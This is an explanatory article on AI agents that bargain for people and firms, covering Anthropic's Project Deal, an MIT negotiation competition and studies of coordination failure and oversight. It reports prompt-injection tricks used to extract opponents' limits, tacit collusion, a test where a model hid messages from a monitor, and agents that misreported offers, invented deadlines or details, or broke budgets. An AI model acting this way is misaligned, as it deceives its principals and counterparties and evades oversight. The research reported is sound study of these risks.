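# AI agents that negotiate with one another for people, firms and governments: coordination failures and the loss of human visibility

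## How agents bargain for people, and the ways it can go wrong

An AI agent is a program that works through a task for someone over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. People and companies now use agents to find goods, haggle over terms and pay, and the other side of the deal is increasingly a program too. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define AI agents as autonomous software that acts in digital environments for human principals. A principal is the person, firm or government for whom an agent acts. Estate agents and lawyers have long acted for principals, but two programs can now open, conduct and close a deal before either principal has looked at it. The result can be one that neither principal wanted and neither can explain.

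### The agent and its instructions

Most of these agents run on a large language model, a system that produces text in reply to text. A model cannot place an order by itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes the loop that turns a model into an agent. The model plans a step towards the goal. The software around it, called the harness, turns the plan into an action such as a search, a message or a payment. The outcome goes back to the model as new text, and the loop starts again. The harness can also contain checkpoints, where the agent stops until a person approves. Whoever deploys the agent decides how many checkpoints there are.

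The principal's wishes also reach the agent as text, usually in a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anything else. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a trial market among the company's staff, each participant first answered questions from the Claude model about the items for sale, the asking prices and the style of negotiation. Anthropic then used the answers to write a system prompt for that person's agent.

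Ordinary shoppers may give their agents much vaguer instructions. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) studies agents that receive only a description of the consumer in words, with no numerical limits, because people may well delegate shopping this way. Such an agent has to guess what the consumer would pay, and without a set limit, nobody can check afterwards whether it overspent.

Details of an agent's prompt can strongly affect the deal it reaches. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract between agents that used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The prompts included a number for patience, meaning how much of a deal's value survives each further round of talks. That number accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split between buyer and seller. A principal can set it to anything, regardless of what a delay would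 really cost, and many will probably leave it at whatever the vendor chose.

### One deal, step by step

Suppose a woman wants to sell an office chair and a man wants to buy one. She tells her agent to accept 30 dollars or more, and he tells his to pay up to 70. Her agent lists the chair at 80 dollars. His agent compares it with a few others and offers 25. Her agent comes down to 65, his goes up to 45, and after another round they settle on 52. His agent then pays. In newer systems, it does so with a signed mandate that lets the seller check its authority to spend. Someone delivers the chair some days later.

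Either person could have reread the instructions before the start, asked to see the shortlist, approved every offer or only the final price, or read the transcript (the stored record of messages and actions) in the evening. Later checks are less useful, since after the payment a person can only complain or ask for a refund.

*BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market for testing agents, counts a transaction as complete once both sides have confirmed it on the platform. It notes that confirmation does not establish that the buyer received the promised item. In its examples of what can go wrong, a seller's agent overstates the condition of an item or promises it to two buyers, and a buyer's agent confirms a purchase before delivery or gives away personal information.

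### What is in use in 2026

Purchasing departments of large firms were early users of negotiating agents. Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate payment terms and discounts with its suppliers, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) says Maersk and Vodafone also use such agents. In an older Fox Business report, *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, Pactum reported talks with 2,000 suppliers at the same time and average savings of 3%.

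Negotiating agents are attractive mostly for contracts that nobody had time to negotiate before. In an interview that 鲍 summarises in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, Vladimir Keil, who runs the purchasing start-up Lio, says that large companies rarely negotiated purchases under 50,000 dollars. He also says that customers hand over authority gradually. At first a person approves the agent's proposal in every round. As trust grows, the customer lets the agent negotiate alone, up to a few thousand dollars and later up to hundreds of thousands. Keil thinks that even an imperfect agent carries almost no risk on purchases that would otherwise not be negotiated at all. But he sells the product, and his claim holds only if the agent cannot agree to something worse than the supplier's first offer.

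Agents are also starting to buy software for companies. In November 2026 Amazon added tools to AWS Marketplace, its online shop for business software, that let a company set an agent's budget and decide which purchases go to a person. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, quotes the Amazon executive in charge as saying that each buyer can decide whether to give its agent full independence.

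Access is patchier for consumers. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported that Meta and OpenAI are among the companies rolling out shopping agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) found that the television retailer QVC let agents complete purchases, while Amazon blocked outside agents and built its own. Walmart has chosen a middle course. Its *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced profiles and a gateway for outside agents. Customers will be able to set spending limits and revoke an agent's access, according to Radar Digital's *Walmart announces Agent Gateway for shopping with AI* (2026).

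Much of this bargaining is still between an agent and a person or an ordinary website. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, banks and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that companies rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. They also found that the agents companies let outsiders talk to mostly do narrow jobs under strict rules. But they saw consumers' agents starting to use companies' services, so a firm's agent can end up dealing with a consumer's agent without the firm having decided that it should.

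### What there is to bargain over

A person's reservation price is the lowest price they would accept as a seller or the highest they would pay as a buyer. In the chair sale, the seller's is 30 dollars and the buyer's is 70, and the difference of 40 dollars is the gains from trade. At a price *p*, she gains *p* − 30 and he gains 70 − *p*, so the price changes how they share the 40 dollars but not the total. At 52 dollars, for example, she gains 22 and he gains 18.

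An agent can fail its principal in three ways here. It can get a poor share of the 40 dollars. It can fail to reach a deal, so that both sides lose the 40 dollars. Or it can accept a price outside the range, such as 25 dollars for the chair, and leave its principal worse off than with no deal.

Two competent agents can fail to agree even when there are 40 dollars to share, mainly because neither knows the other's limit. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describe a trade-off: a tougher demand brings more if the other side accepts, but makes a refusal more likely. Suppose the woman's agent can name one final price and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be 40 or 70 dollars. Asking 69 earns 39 dollars half of the time, or 19.50 on average, while asking 39 earns 9 dollars every time. The agent is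 therefore right to ask 69, even though it loses a sale with 10 dollars of gains if the buyer's limit is 40. Hammond and colleagues conclude that general advances in AI may not fix this kind of failure, because it comes from incentives rather than a lack of skill.

In Liang and Xu's experiments, agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and secured 95.4% of the possible gains, ignoring losses from delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with the theoretical benchmark of 1.25. When waiting reduced the value of a deal, the delay used up between 21% and 34% of the possible gains.

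More worryingly, in 19.2% of negotiations the weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side. The middle group did so in 0.6% and the strongest in none. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the cost databases, approval rules and human sign-off that surround real purchasing systems, so 19.2% is not an estimate of what happens at Walmart. The result does show the kind of loss those safeguards are meant to catch, and it casts doubt on the idea that an imperfect agent is nearly free of risk.

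### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures that arise between agents by what the agents want and by whether anybody wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal. In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on different rules of the road. One learned the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian convention of moving left. Both models had the goal of letting the vehicle through, and each followed a good rule, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5%). Untrained copies failed twice.

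Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach one outcome although another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In this sense, conflict doesn't require hostility. An assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the others. If everyone's assistant did this, restaurants would fill up with bookings that nobody would honour, and it would be harder for everyone to eat out. The failed chair sale is also an example of conflict.

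Collusion is cooperation, usually secret, at a third party's expense. Suppose two people are selling identical chairs and each would accept 30 dollars. Competition should push the price down towards 30. If their agents both hold out for 65, both sellers do better and the buyer pays more. The agents can do this without exchanging messages, by reacting to each other's prices, which economists call tacit collusion.

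Hammond and colleagues think that miscoordination will tend to fade as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may make the outcome worse.

*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) summarises earlier work on consumer negotiations in which agents sometimes ignored their users' budget limits and sometimes deadlocked although a deal was possible. The deadlocks are conflict in the sense above, but the budget failures fall outside all three groups because they involve only one agent doing its job badly.

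Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that make such failures more likely: information that only one side has, network effects, selection pressures that favour undesirable behaviour, feedback between agents that adapt to one another, difficulty making credible commitments and trusting them, goals or abilities that appear only in groups of agents, and security weaknesses specific to such groups. When their report came out in February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

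A language model receives both its principal's instructions and the other side's messages as text, and it can confuse the two. Prompt injection exploits this security weakness by placing text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent takes it for an instruction. A seller's agent might send what looks like a notice from the system's operator, asking the buyer's agent to state its best and final offer. If the buyer's agent complies, the seller's agent learns about the 70 dollars and can ask for 69. MIT Sloan describes an entrant in a negotiation competition that did very well with a trick like this.

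### Why testing one agent at a time is not enough

In the driving experiment, the American-trained model would pass a test on American rules and the other model would pass a test in India, so the fault lies in how the two combine. Reid and colleagues note more generally that such failures can't be broken down into the failures of individual agents, so somebody has to examine the whole system.

Bargaining results depend on the opponent in the same way. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, Google's models split the gains about evenly when they played against copies of themselves. Google's strongest model took 67% when it was the buyer against other vendors' strongest models. A firm that had tested its agent only against a copy would have expected about half.

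Many agents making the same choice at once could also empty a warehouse or push up a price, even if each choice is sensible, and no test of a single agent would reveal that. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026) reports that, in a study by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, when one shopping agent chose a product, at least one other agent chose it too 73% of the time.

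Hammond and colleagues go furthest, arguing that capable agents can produce disastrous outcomes together even when they serve their principals faithfully and have very similar goals. Their claim gives little indication of how often this happens. Testing agents individually is still worthwhile because it can catch many ordinary faults, such as exceeding a budget, and Reid and colleagues note that many failures between agents begin as the failure of one. Joint tests are harder to arrange because rival developers would have to let their agents interact before release, and they have commercial reasons not to.

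### What a person needs in order to see

If tests before release miss problems, someone has to notice them once the agents are in use. Reid and colleagues describe oversight as keeping agents' activity visible so that the people responsible can interpret it and intervene. People can do this only if they have access to what the agents say and do, understand it, and have enough time to act.

The simplest barrier to access is that each side of a deal keeps its own records. The woman with the chair can read her own agent's transcript, but not the buyer's instructions or his agent's written reasoning. Purchases can also cross from one company's system to another's. PYMNTS reports that when a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent takes over the basket. The full history of that purchase is presumably split between the two companies. Agents can also influence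 one another without sending messages, for instance by reading and changing the same files, and a complete log of messages would not record that influence.

People can read every word that agents exchange and still miss what is happening. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model had to hide a message for another inside harmless-looking text while an equally capable model monitored it. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time. Less dramatic cases are probably more common. Vendors' models differ in how they bargain, and in Liang and Xu's pairings of strong models, swapping which vendor's model sold and which bought changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. A manager who read one of those transcripts would see a courteous exchange of offers and an acceptable price, because the imbalance only shows up across hundreds of deals.

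Even if all of Pactum's 2,000 simultaneous negotiations were on file in clear English, one person spending five minutes on each would need about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks, to read them. Fox Business reported that the chatbot closed deals in days. Pausing for review before each signature would give the reader time, but it would remove most of the speed for which the company bought the agent.

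The usual compromise is a threshold based on deal size. An executive at Vanta, a company that helps firms with security checks on vendors, told Shao that he expects agents to make more of the small, frequent purchases alone, while deals of seven figures and up will always involve a human. This puts human attention where a single mistake costs most, but leaves the small purchases unwatched. Liang and Xu warn that one systematic error can recur across thousands of such contracts, each too small to reach a person.

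## Project Deal: 69 people represented by stronger and weaker models

In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, let AI agents trade their belongings for them. Anthropic published the results as *Project Deal* in April 2026. Normally, someone who uses an agent sees only one outcome and can't tell what a different agent would have got them. In this experiment, the same people offered the same things in four markets at once, which let Anthropic measure how much more a better agent gets for its user.

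### How the market worked

Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes, and the interviews shaped the agents' instructions. One volunteer, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. Each volunteer had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

The agents traded in channels on Slack, the company's messaging system. Software gave them turns at random, and an agent could use its turn to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary English, without a fixed procedure. They never consulted the people they represented, either while haggling or before agreeing to a price. Anthropic adds in a footnote that it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way.

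In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, Opus users could have started with better goods or shrewder instructions only by chance. Participants could watch two of the markets on Slack. Anthropic didn't tell them which market was real or how the markets differed until they had filled in a survey.

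In the real market, Opus represented everyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, from more than 500 listed items, and people then brought the goods to the office and swapped them. So nobody lost actual money by having Haiku. The losses Anthropic reports are what people would have lost if a mixed market had counted.

### What the stronger model was worth

The table shows Anthropic's main estimates. The p-value is the probability that a gap at least this large would occur by chance if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

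| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | 2.68 dollars higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | 2.45 dollars lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average item cost $20.05, so the price effects were about 13% for sellers and 12% for buyers. The average participant took part in five or six deals, and over that many deals a person represented by Haiku would have been roughly $14 worse off on price.

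Anthropic warns that the price estimates may overstate Opus's bargaining skill, because Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities. A narrower comparison, limited to the 44 items that Opus sold in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku sold in the other, gives a similar result. Opus got $3.64 more on average.

### The same bike for 65 and 38 dollars

Rowan wanted a bicycle, and a colleague, Celine, had a folding bike with worn tyres and a faulty latch. When Opus represented both of them, Rowan's agent said it had up to 100 dollars to spend. Celine's agent asked for 75, Rowan's offered 55, and they settled on 65. When Haiku represented Celine, the bike sold to Rowan for 38.

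Suppose Celine would have accepted as little as $30 for the bike and Rowan would have paid up to $80 (both limits are invented). The gains from trade are then $50. At a price of $65, Celine gains $35 and Rowan gains $15. At $38, she gains $8 and he gains $42. The weaker agent costs Celine $27, which Rowan gains, so the total is still $50. If her agent had failed to sell the bike, they would have lost the whole $50 between them.

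The price effects in Project Deal are therefore transfers from people with Haiku to the people they traded with. The missing deals could be worse if the market lost them altogether, but that isn't certain. If a Haiku agent handles a buyer badly, the buyer may get something similar from another seller's Opus agent, so the deal has only moved. Anthropic's totals show no obvious drop in the number of deals. The real market, where every agent was Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three markets, two of which mixed the models, averaged about 199.

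### Whether the losers noticed

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 was balanced and 1 and 7 were unfair to one side or the other. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents may not realise they are worse off.

Participants also ranked their bundles of purchases and sales from the four markets. Twenty-eight of them had Opus as their agent in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen of these participants ranked the Opus bundle higher, and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher.

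If all 28 had chosen by tossing a coin, 17 or more would have picked Opus about 17% of the time. A split at least this uneven in either direction would come up about 34% of the time, which agrees with Anthropic's p-value of 0.345. So the ranking doesn't show that people could tell the difference.

The result also doesn't show that people couldn't notice a difference. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Even if 70% of all such people preferred their Opus bundle, a sample of 28 would reach that threshold only about half the time. The data fit a true share anywhere from about 42% to 76%, and at the upper end of that range, most people would have noticed something.

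The fairness ratings are better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, though they measure something slightly different. A seller who would have taken 30 dollars for a broken bike can honestly call 38 fair. The rankings reflect both price and the choice of goods, and a person might sensibly prefer a bundle with a better book to one that was 14 dollars cheaper.

Unlike ordinary users, these participants also saw the results of all four markets in the survey, so they could compare both prices for the bike. Outside an experiment, a company that makes thousands of sales can try two models and compare the averages, but a consumer who makes five or six purchases a year has too few to do the same.

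### Tough instructions and high asking prices

Some participants wanted a gentle agent, including one who said he was trading with coworkers and didn't want to come across as a haggler. A different participant told his agent to start with very low offers and negotiate hard. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's.

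The instruction made little difference. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more on average, which could easily be chance. Aggressive sellers got about 6 dollars more per item, but they had also named asking prices about 26 dollars higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the advantage shrank to about 1 dollar and was no longer statistically significant.

Anthropic takes this to mean that instructions mattered much less than the model. That seems right for negotiating style, which the MIT negotiation competition tested on a far larger scale. But an asking price is also an instruction, and asking prices account for most of those 6 dollars. The asking price also seems to have mattered when Opus and Haiku sold the same lab-grown ruby. Opus asked for 60 dollars, several buyers competed, and the price rose to 65. Haiku asked for 40 and came down to 35.

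A later experiment at Salesforce supports this reading. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents could work out what the other side valued but didn't reliably use this knowledge to get a better deal. The final agreements mostly followed the opening offers. If this holds more widely, a person may get a better deal by choosing a good opening price than by telling their agent to be tough.

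Other studies differ on how much instructions matter. Anthropic notes some tension between its results and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies affected their agents' performance. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, a single number for patience explained most of the split. But in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which employees in six offices traded books through Claude agents, the researchers reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions. These experiments may not conflict, because they vary so much in what counts as a change of instructions.

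### The duplicate snowboard

One participant discovered at the exchange that his agent had bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned. The choice suited his taste, but the agent had no information about his belongings and no way to ask him.

A second identical snowboard is worth little to someone who already has one, however low the price. The agent acted on a reservation price that was wrong for its principal. The deal could have produced substantial gains from trade by the agents' figures while the two people together gained little or lost. Anthropic's price comparisons would not detect this kind of failure, and a more skilful negotiator would only have bought the same unwanted board for less.

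*Project Swap* directly measured how well agents knew the preferences of the people they represented. Each participant ranked ten books, and their agent tried to predict the ranking after a chat of about five minutes. The agent put 61% of the pairs in the right order. That may be surprisingly good for so short a conversation, as Anthropic says, but it is only about 27 of 45 pairs, and guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

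Agents can also fill such gaps with inventions. In *Project Deal*, an agent arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog apologised for a slow reply and blamed it on moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The day with the dog went ahead anyway. Between strangers, an invented detail about the goods could lead to a dispute. The court case Quoine v B2C2 concerned whether principals are bound by what their programs agreed.

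### How far an office market carries over

The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with their colleagues. Each was given $100 to spend and spent less than $60 on average. It isn't surprising that they were good-humoured about the results, or that 46% said they would pay for such a service. Anthropic acknowledges that the volunteers selected themselves and that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

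These limits don't undermine the comparison between Opus and Haiku, since both models represented the same kind of people, but they make the size of the gap a poor guide to other markets. A shop that profits from every extra dollar would have reason to train its agent to exploit weaknesses in its customers' agents, and nobody in the office was doing that. The gap between a retailer's best model and a free one on a customer's phone could also be wider than the gap between Opus and Haiku.

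### Buyers and sellers with opposite aims

In an earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents represented no real people and traded no real goods, but the sellers did try to make as much money as possible. The researchers collected data on 100 real products, from electronics to cars and houses, and had agents haggle over a sample of 50. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer knew its budget. Budgets ranged from 20% above the list price to 20% below the seller's cost. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba played both roles against one another and themselves.

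Zhu and colleagues compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, with deals in which a weaker model replaced one of them. Weaker buyers paid between 1% and 2% more. Weaker sellers did much worse, with GPT-3.5 receiving 14.13% less than DeepSeek-R1 had.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) and the paper itself both report this as a loss of up to 14% in profit. But the underlying figures are sale prices, so the loss of profit was probably much larger. Two strong agents settled about 6% below the list price on average. If an item listed at $100 cost the seller $75, that would leave a profit of $19. When GPT-3.5 sold to the same strong buyer, it gave a discount of about 17%, which would leave $8.

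In this study the choice of model mattered far more for the seller than for the buyer, whereas in *Project Deal* the two effects were almost equal. The reason isn't clear, but in *Project Deal* ordinary people set the prices of used goods with no list price to refer to, which may have given a good buyer more room to negotiate.

Some agents also broke their instructions. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who wanted to spend 500 dollars on an iPhone that cost 1,000, and whose agent negotiated a discount and bought it for 900. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, exceeded its budget in 11.76% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.25%, compared with 0.36% for the most careful model. As sellers, the two models agreed to prices below cost in 7.91% and 5.75% of cases. Zhu and colleagues included budgets for which no sensible deal existed to see whether agents would walk away, so the rates would presumably be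 lower in ordinary shopping.

Generous budgets caused a different problem. A spending limit protects a principal from heavy losses, but an agent may also treat it as a target. Agents with plenty of money tended to accept the first price within budget, and the average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Some agents told the seller their budget when asked, whereas Rowan's cowboy had volunteered it. The seller then aimed for that number, and some buyers ended up paying more than the list price.

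In June 2025, Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that he wouldn't trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase and advised people to use shopping agents only to search for information. All nine models are now old.

### Newer models, and users who stay involved

The cruder mistakes seem to become rarer as models improve. In Liang and Xu's tests, the strongest group of models never accepted a loss-making contract. The inequality is more persistent because it depends on how an agent compares with its opponent. *The Illusion of Rationality* found that some leading models of late 2025 consistently beat and exploited weaker ones.

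Better models also make mistakes that a check on the price would miss. In *BazaarBench*, the simulated second-hand market, the platform didn't reserve an item once a seller had accepted an offer, so each agent had to remember what it had already promised. All five tested models tried to promise the same item to several buyers, 71 times in total under ordinary instructions and 107 times when they had sales targets and deadlines. More capable models weren't clearly less likely to do this. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 did it 16 times and agreed 214 sales, while the older GPT-5.4 did it 7 times and agreed 202.

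*Project Deal* did not allow agents to consult the people they represented, an obvious remedy for problems like the snowboards and double promises. Pan, Lyu and colleagues tested this remedy in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), using 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games with eight models. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. In some runs the agent received only a written statement of the user's preferences. In others it could ask the user questions throughout and needed the user's consent to the final deal.

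Agents with a user to consult earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 7% when the user took part only in a conversation at the start, which is close to the arrangement in *Project Deal*. There was no gain when the user gave only empty replies such as "I'll leave it to you". Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Anthropic's office market, gained the most, at 19%. Consultation might therefore narrow the gap between people with good and bad agents. But the simulated user was itself a capable model, and Haiku's gain may have come from that model's skill, so a tired person answering messages on a phone might help less.

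Most of the gain from consultation also came at the other side's expense. It was largest in games about splitting a fixed sum or agreeing on a single price. Consultation had no significant effect in the two games where both players could gain by trading things they valued differently. If everyone's agent consulted its principal, much of the advantage might cancel out.

Having a user present also made the agents less honest. They misled or pressured the other side about twice as often as they did without a user, and in 14.3% of games they misled or pressured their own user. In one example from Pan and colleagues, an agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Other agents claimed to have sent counteroffers they never sent, or invented a deadline to hurry the user into agreeing. The users had to approve the final deal, but they could see only their private conversation with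 their agent, not what the two agents said to each other.

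## The MIT negotiation competition and the Google DeepMind trading games

Anthropic's office market suggested that the choice of model matters more than an instruction to bargain hard. Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with several colleagues, tested instructions more thoroughly in an online competition in February 2025. Every agent ran on the same model, so the agents differed only in their creators' instructions.

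### One model and hundreds of prompts

The competition attracted 278 people from more than 40 countries, about 31% of whom had considerable or extensive negotiating experience. After practising with sales of a used lamp, each wrote a prompt that had to work in any role. In the first round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. The entrants then saw their results and revised their prompts. In the final, 197 agents negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair. In both rounds, each agent met every other agent twice per scenario, once in each role, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

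The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each system prompt first told the model to act as if it knew nothing about negotiation and to rely only on the advice that followed. The prompt then gave the role, the facts of the case and the entrant's text. The opening instruction made the competition a good test of prompts, but the results probably overstate how much a prompt matters in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to ignore what it knows.

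The organisers measured two kinds of success. Value claimed is what an agent gets for its own side. For furniture, this was the gap between the price and the agent's best alternative, such as selling the chair to a second-hand shop. In the contract talks, it was the agent's score on a private list of what each term was worth to it, up to 3,500 points. Value created is the two sides' points added together. It can grow if the landlord cares most about the length of the lease and the tenant about the rent, and each gives way on the term that matters less to it. The organisers also counted messages and had the agents rate how the other side had treated them.

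Impasses, meaning talks that ended without a deal, were common. They occurred in 25% of the table negotiations, 32% of those over the chair, 31% of the employment talks and 37% of the rental talks. Neither side earned anything from an impasse in the furniture sales. In the contract talks, an impasse earned each side 500 points, or 1,000 together, while a completed contract earned the two sides a combined total of about 4,300 points (employment) or 5,500 points (rental).

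### What friendly agents earned

Another model, GPT-4.5, scored every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and understanding toward the other side) and for dominance (pressing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. The table shows how much more or less an agent earned if its prompt scored 50 points higher for warmth.

| Scenario | Average earnings | Effect of warmth, impasses included | Effect of warmth when there was a deal |
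| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 |
| Chair | $28 | +$3 | −$1 (not significant) |
| Employment contract | 1,634 points | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +226 points | −90 points |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though they usually got slightly less from each one. In the rental talks, an extra 50 points of warmth was associated with about 520 more points of value created. The deals themselves were no better for the two sides combined, so nearly all of this gain must have come from a deal rate roughly 12 percentage points higher.

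Dominance had weaker effects. A 50-point increase in dominance raised earnings in the chair sale by about $3 but had no significant effect on average earnings elsewhere. It also lengthened conversations by about two messages.

MIT Sloan describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, whose creator had told it to be ruthless and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to earn much. Therapist 2.0 was told to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned to get as much value as it could from the deal. It did well at both. Warmth alone could lose an agent money. In one chair sale, the very friendly Mr. Nice Guy asked for $100, and the buyer replied that a local shop had a similar chair for $120. Although this was a reason for the buyer to pay more, Mr. Nice Guy cut its price to $90 and eventually sold for $80.

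These effects are real but small, as warmth and dominance together explained 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned from one negotiation to the next. Nobody assigned the styles at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, also quotes Curhan as cautioning that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to put up with bad treatment.

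An agent's warmth benefited its opponent more than the agent itself. In the table sale, an agent gained about $13.50 from facing an opponent 50 points warmer, more than twice what it gained from being 50 points warmer itself. The other scenarios showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. After the first round, people who stayed in the competition made their agents less warm and more dominant on average, even though warmer agents had done better. The organisers suspect that competitive pressure caused the change. If companies tune their agents in the same way, more negotiations could fail without any company intending it.

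### Tricks and preparation

Inject+Voss, which used prompt injection to extract opponents' best offers, was among the best entries at claiming value. If an opponent later proposed something worse than the offer it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that, a technique from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. Opponents rated Inject+Voss among the worst 12% of agents to deal with, which lowered its overall ranking because the competition rewarded a good impression. A one-off sale between strangers may carry no such penalty. Newer models may resist this trick better, although sellers' attempts to manipulate buyers' agents were still a concern in Magentic Marketplace, a larger simulated market.

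The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared in writing before each of its nearly 400 negotiations per scenario, working through its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it should walk away. Business schools have taught this preparation for decades, but people rarely have time to do it so thoroughly. In the contract talks, written preparation earned more points than any other approach. NegoMate also ranked in the top 1% for value created, and its opponents were almost as satisfied as those of any other agent. Its prompt told it to hide its notes from the other side.

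### Why good agents can still miss a good deal

Preparation and good manners can prevent many impasses, but some have a cause that skill doesn't remove. In the earlier chair sale, the seller would accept 30 dollars and the buyer would pay 70. Suppose each knows only that the other's limit is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 dollars. Their agents use a split-the-difference auction, in which each submits one sealed price. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise there is no deal.

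An agent that submits its true limit concedes more than it needs to, but the further it moves from that limit, the less likely a sale becomes. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In the best-known one, a seller with limit *c* asks for 25 + 2*c*/3, and a buyer with limit *v* offers 25/3 + 2*v*/3. Here the seller asks for 45, the buyer offers 55, and they trade at 50.

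Her agent can do no better than asking for 45 dollars. Given the information the agent has, the buyer's offer could be anything from about 8 to 75 dollars, so there are 30 whole-dollar steps above 45. Asking for one dollar more would earn an extra 50 cents on each of those steps, or 15 dollars in total. But it would also lose the sale on one step, where the agent would have made about 15 dollars, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

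If the buyer's limit were 50, his agent would offer only 41.67, and they would miss a deal worth 20 dollars. Under the two formulas, they trade only when his limit is at least 25 dollars above hers, a quarter of the range.

If *d* is the difference between the two limits as a fraction of the range, a difference of *d* has probability density 1 − *d* and is worth *d*. Integrating *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1 gives 1/6, the average gain if every worthwhile deal happened. Integrating from 1/4 to 1 gives 9/64, the agents' average gain. The agents therefore get 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%, even though they miss 7 in 16 of the worthwhile deals, because the deals they miss are the least valuable.

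Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that better rules can't solve this. Their theorem applies when each side knows only its own limit and neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. If both sides pursue their own interests, are free to walk away and receive no outside money, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens. In the chair example, 27/32 is the most that any procedure can achieve on average.

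More skill doesn't help, since the theorem assumes that both sides bargain perfectly. If both agents submitted their true limits, they would make every worthwhile deal. But if the seller's agent is honest, the buyer's agent gains most by offering two thirds of its limit, which raises the average buyer's gain by a third and cuts the average seller's by more than half. Two programs could in principle show each other their instructions, but a principal who expected this would have a reason to write a false limit into the prompt.

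The theorem probably explains only some of the impasses at MIT. Completed contracts there were worth four or five times as much as an impasse, so many of the failures look like poor bargaining by a weak model.

### Trading chips

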